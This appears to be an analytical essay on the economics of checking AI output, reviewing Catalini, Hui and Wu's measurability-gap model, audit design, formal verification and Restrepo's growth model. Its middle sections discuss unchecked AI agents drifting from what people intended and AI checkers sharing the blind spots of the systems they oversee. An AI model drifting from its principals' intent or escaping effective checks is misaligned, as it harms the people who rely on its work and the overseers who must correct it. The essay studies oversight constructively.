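Suppose the project with 500 reports announces it will read 40% of them, chosen at random, and pay only for valid reports it has read. A weak submitter now expects to receive $4 for $5 of work and stays away, while an experienced one expects $30 and still submits. The project receives 100 reports, reads 40 and gains $2,000. It could have gained $5,000 by reading all 100, but the weak reports would return if submitters found out, so the rule works only if the project keeps to it even when the reports look good.

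Audits can also deter careless work from people whom the project would like to keep. Suppose contributors are supposed to check their AI's output before submitting it, and skipping this check saves a contributor $50 of effort. The project audits each submission with probability *a* and imposes a penalty *F* on anyone who skipped the check. Skipping no longer pays when

*a* × *F* > $50.

If the project audits 5% of submissions, the penalty has to exceed $1,000. At $100 an audit, the project spends an average of $5 per submission, instead of the $100 per submission it would spend to read everything.

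The calculation assumes that an audit always reveals whether the contributor did the check. Usually an auditor can only look for errors in the output. Suppose unchecked outputs are wrong 20% of the time and checked ones 2% of the time, and that an audit catches 80% of errors. An audit then leads to a penalty for 16% of unchecked outputs and 1.6% of checked ones. Skipping the check raises the chance of a penalty by only 14.4 percentage points per audit, so if the project audits 5% of submissions, the penalty must exceed about $6,900 to deter skipping. If the penalty is capped at $1,000, the project has to audit more than a third of submissions.

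It would be cheaper to ask contributors for a record of the check, such as a test log, so that auditors can see directly whether the check was done. The $1,000 penalty would then be enough again, as long as the record is hard to fake.

Few projects can fine anyone $1,000. They usually exclude the contributor instead, which is only as severe as the loss of future access is to that person. Someone who can open a new account in a minute loses almost nothing, so audits work better if the project knows who its contributors are or holds a deposit from them.

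In mathematics, Lean could reduce audits to the one step that needs an expert, which is comparing the formal statement with the paper. An archive could require Lean code for every main theorem, have software check all the proofs, and ask an expert to make this comparison for a random 10% of papers. If each comparison costs $50, the average is $5 a paper. When a mismatch is easy to see and the archive bars the author for a year, even a small chance of an audit could lead authors to compare the statements themselves. Theorems like the classification of finite simple groups would need a separate arrangement, because an expert could spend two weeks on the definitions alone.

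## The claim that human checking will limit what AI can do

In the GDPval estimates, review time capped an expert's speedup at about 3.6 times, however good the AI's drafts became. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this idea to the whole economy. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work people do, will make work almost free to produce, but checking it will still take scarce human time, so growth will depend on how much people can check.

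### Two costs for every task

In the paper's model, every task has an automation cost and a checking cost. A firm automates a task if an AI agent can do it for less than a person's wage. A task is verifiable if an expert can check the result for less than the checking budget, the most anyone would pay for a check. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to check.

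Suppose an economy has five equally important tasks. A person earns $100 for doing any of them, and the checking budget is $50.

| Task | Automation cost | Checking cost | Cheap enough to automate | Cheap enough to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a customer's email | $1 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| Reconciling accounts | $5 | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| Planning a ten-year investment | $20 | $400 | Yes | No |
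| Repairing a leaking pipe | $600 | $10 | No | Yes |
| Settling a family dispute | $900 | $300 | No | No |

Three tasks are cheap enough to automate and three are cheap enough to check, so the gap is zero even though AI writes the investment plan and nobody checks it. The pipe repair is cheap enough to check but too expensive to automate, so it offsets the investment plan in the subtraction. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The risk comes from tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check, which make up 20% of the tasks here.

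If automation costs fall by 90%, AI can repair the pipe for $60 and settle the dispute for $90. All five tasks are now cheap enough to automate, but still only three are cheap enough to check. The gap is 40%, which is also the share of tasks that AI does without an affordable check.

In the model, the cost of checking is the expert's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to appear, divided by the expert's experience. The investment plan is expensive to check, even if reading it takes only an afternoon, because an expert who approves it remains responsible for ten years.

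### Fewer juniors, shared blind spots and other people's losses

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become harder as automation spreads, because people learn to judge work by doing it. Their equation adds up the time people spend doing tasks and practising them, and subtracts the experience that fades. Experience settles at

(time spent doing + time spent practising) / (rate of fading).

Suppose people spend 40% of their time doing tasks and 10% practising, and their experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience settles at 5. If automation reduces the time they spend on tasks to 10%, their experience falls to 2, and every check costs 2.5 times as much. Checking the reconciled accounts now costs $75, which is over the budget, so AI does three of the five tasks without an affordable check. The first half of the decline in experience takes about seven years, so firms may not notice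 it at first. To prevent the decline, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising.

There is some evidence for the beginning of this chain. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work rather than supporting it. This shows that some juniors are missing from these occupations, but not that there will be too few good checkers later. In the equation, people also gain no experience from checking. If they spent the freed time checking, and learned as much from it as from doing the work, experience would not fall.

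The experts who remain also help to automate their own jobs, because their corrections become training data for the next model.

Firms can respond by having AI check AI. That lowers the price of a check, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Judges built on today's best models do make many of the same mistakes. In the model, this speeds up the loss of *alignment*, the degree to which the agents' work serves what people intended. With a share *T* of human time spent on oversight and a gap of *G*, alignment settles at

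*T* / (*T* + *ηG*),

where *η* measures how quickly unchecked agents drift. Using AI checkers multiplies *η* by a penalty, which Catalini and colleagues assume is much greater than 1. How much greater matters a lot. If AI checkers narrowed the gap from 40% to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 4 before alignment got worse.

Finally, firms may not bear the losses from unchecked work. Suppose 10% of AI-written investment plans are wrong, and each wrong one costs $2,000. An unchecked plan then costs $220, which is $20 to produce plus $200 in expected losses, while a person would write a reliable one for $100. A firm that bears the whole loss would use the person. A firm that bears less than 40% of it would use the AI, since its own expected cost would be below $100. Catalini and colleagues conclude that weak liability leads firms to use too much unchecked AI and spend too little on checks.

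### Three ways to keep up

Catalini and colleagues name three forces that could prevent this outcome. One is *observability*, meaning tools that condense what an agent did so an expert can assess it quickly. If such a tool halved the $75 cost of checking the accounts, the check would fit the budget again.

Another is *accelerated mastery*, in which people use AI simulations to gain the experience they no longer get at work. Catalini and colleagues argue that simulations can bring people only as far as the frontier of current knowledge, because AI could automate any task that someone can simulate perfectly.

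They call the third *graceful degradation*. Developers design agents to fall back on cautious behavior when people can't check them. An agent might draft the investment plan, for example, but not commit any money to it. This limits the damage that unchecked outputs can do, but doesn't reduce their number.

Catalini and colleagues also recommend stricter liability and compulsory insurance, which would give firms a reason to pay for checks.

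### What the equations prove

The equations imply that if more computing lowers the cost of automation and nothing else changes, the share of tasks worth automating rises to 100%. They also imply that the share people can afford to check rises with experience and with the checking budget, and that alignment decays exponentially if people stop overseeing agents while the gap is positive.

The widening gap, however, follows almost directly from the assumption, built into the formulas, that computing power affects the cost of automation but not the cost of human checking. The definition of human checking has a similar effect, because it covers only what software can't yet do. Once a check becomes routine enough for software to run, such as a test of a program, that check counts as ordinary AI work in the model. The remaining human checking therefore stays expensive by definition, though there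 may be less and less of it.

The result about experience also depends on holding experts' wages fixed. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience, so more experienced experts charge more per check. If wages did so across the whole economy, losing experience would make checks cheaper, the opposite of the main result.

The production formula in Catalini and colleagues' paper doesn't imply their claim that human checking strictly caps the value AI can create. The formula raises human oversight and verifiable AI work each to an exponent, then multiplies the results. If both exponents are one-half, four times as much verifiable AI work doubles the economy's effective labor, even with no extra oversight. This can continue indefinitely, so scarce oversight slows growth without stopping it. For a strict cap, the verifiable share of AI work would have to shrink as fast as the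 total amount grows. In the core model, that share depends on which kinds of task people can afford to check, not on the amount of work.

The economy in the model can still collapse, because the model subtracts the damage done by unchecked, misaligned work from the economy's output. If alignment and the verifiable share stay the same, four times as many agents do four times the damage but produce less than four times the output. Eventually the damage uses up everything the economy would otherwise consume or invest. This could happen only if firms kept adding agents even once each new one did more harm than good, so the danger depends on firms not bearing the losses their agents cause.

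Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model. They take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing as given, and their graphs use illustrative values. Readers therefore can't use the model to estimate how large the gap is today or when it might become dangerous. Catalini and colleagues have also left the full mathematics of several extensions, including the market for checking, to a later version.

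Early responses have mostly described the argument rather than tested it. Clark (2026) summarized it sympathetically in his newsletter (*Import AI 447*). Farsight, which interviewed Catalini, praised the paper's clarity about the problems of large-scale AI but criticized it for being less simple than its title implies. Farsight also called the paper an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations at once. The recommendations are much more definite than an uncalibrated model can justify.

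### Checks that get cheaper too

The most direct objection is that AI is making some checks much cheaper. In *formal verification*, software checks a proof that a program has a stated property, much as Lean checks proofs of theorems. This used to be practical only for a few critical programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would be $4 million, so a proof was worth buying only if it prevented more than $4 million in losses.

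Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Mathematics has changed in a similar way. Experts needed months to verify the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a version that a computer can check in 11 days.

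These checks also avoid the problem of shared blind spots, because the proof checker is a short program that people can examine closely, and it didn't learn from the same data as the model. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again.

But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. One of the 123 libraries is for a type of processor called RISC-V. Its proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the library does everything its users want. People still have to decide which properties matter, as they do with theorem statements in Lean. For many tasks, including the investment plan, nobody can write down a property that would settle whether the result is good.

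AI may learn to judge some of that work as well. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Existing AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the best of these evaluators and agreed with the scientists about as much as human peer reviewers do. Such a checker costs very little to run once experts have supplied the ratings. But the scientists rated untested ideas, so the model learned their opinions, including any mistakes they share.

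### Outputs that people can test by using them

Sometimes nobody needs to check an output in advance, because people can soon find out whether it works by using it. Suppose an AI redesigns a shop's website, and a bad design would lose the shop $100,000 a day. An expert review costs $2,000. The shop can instead show the design to 1% of its customers for a day, which risks only $1,000 and may reveal more than the review would.

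This works when errors appear quickly and the overseer can limit or reverse the damage. In the model, quick errors also make such tasks cheap to check. The method is useless for a ten-year investment and dangerous for a drug with delayed side effects. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

The same difference exists within science. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that researchers can check candidate solutions in mathematics and program search at negligible cost, often as soon as an AI produces them. Tests in biomedicine are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. Faster human judgement would not remove that delay, because the researchers are waiting for the experiment.

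### Growth without human checkers

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about people's role in growth. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work without human input or guidance, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck work*, which is essential for growth, such as producing energy or making decisions, from *supplementary work*, such as arts and crafts, which is useful but which the economy can keep growing without more of.

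Restrepo proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If only people did this work, it would become scarcer relative to everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing power instead. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, so labor's share of total income falls toward zero.

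Checking could be bottleneck work of this kind. Suppose people can check 1,000 outputs a day while AI produces a million. Each check becomes very valuable, so firms have a strong reason to develop AI that can do it. Even if an AI check needed 10,000 times as much computing as writing the output, Restrepo's reasoning implies that computing would eventually become cheap enough for AI to do the checking, so a shortage of human checkers would be temporary.

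Human checking could still limit AI for a long time. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At those figures, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the brains of eight billion people. The result about labor's share is about what happens long after that and gives no date for when AI will be able to check its own work.

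The more basic disagreement is whether computing power can replace human checkers. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for any disadvantage AI has. That is plausible if a checker's mistakes vary from one check to the next, but not if it always makes the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI work without human oversight produces output that looks valuable but isn't. Restrepo's assumptions rule out such output, and theirs rule out cheap, independent AI checks, so neither model can settle the question.

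*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that between these extremes, people continue to do some bottleneck work and keep a positive share of income if that work needs too much computing to automate. The paper is about physical work, such as moving around and handling objects, but the same reasoning would apply to checks that only people can do.

### Where work stalls now

Evidence about current delays can't test a long-run model, but it can show whether checking is already the main delay. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

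This suggests that ideas now come faster than tests. It doesn't show that human judgement is the limit, because tests may be held up by a lack of equipment, materials or money. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that tasks AI may not yet be good at still hold back discovery. If so, discovery is limited partly by work AI can't yet do, whereas Catalini and colleagues are concerned with work it does so cheaply that people can't keep up with checking it.

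A longer backlog isn't necessarily a loss either. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora is never worse off for having more boxes, even if she leaves most of them closed. If scientists can tell which hypotheses are most promising, they can test better ones than before.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, measured behavior more directly, using over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when a task needed more expertise. That fits the idea that difficult work needs more oversight. But the messages don't show how long the scientists spent on oversight, or how often they checked an answer elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

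Success rates for AI agents also do not include checking time. Suppose a company's agents complete 45% of their tasks, up from 20% six months earlier. They still fail at more than half, so checking is not the only limit on their usefulness.

The rise could still change whether delegation is worthwhile. Based on the times measured in GDPval, delegating saves time only if people accept more than 28% of drafts. If every completed task is good enough to accept, the company's agents have passed that threshold. But the company can't tell from the success rates alone whether delegating saves time, because its staff may need more or less time than GDPval's experts to find out which tasks succeeded.
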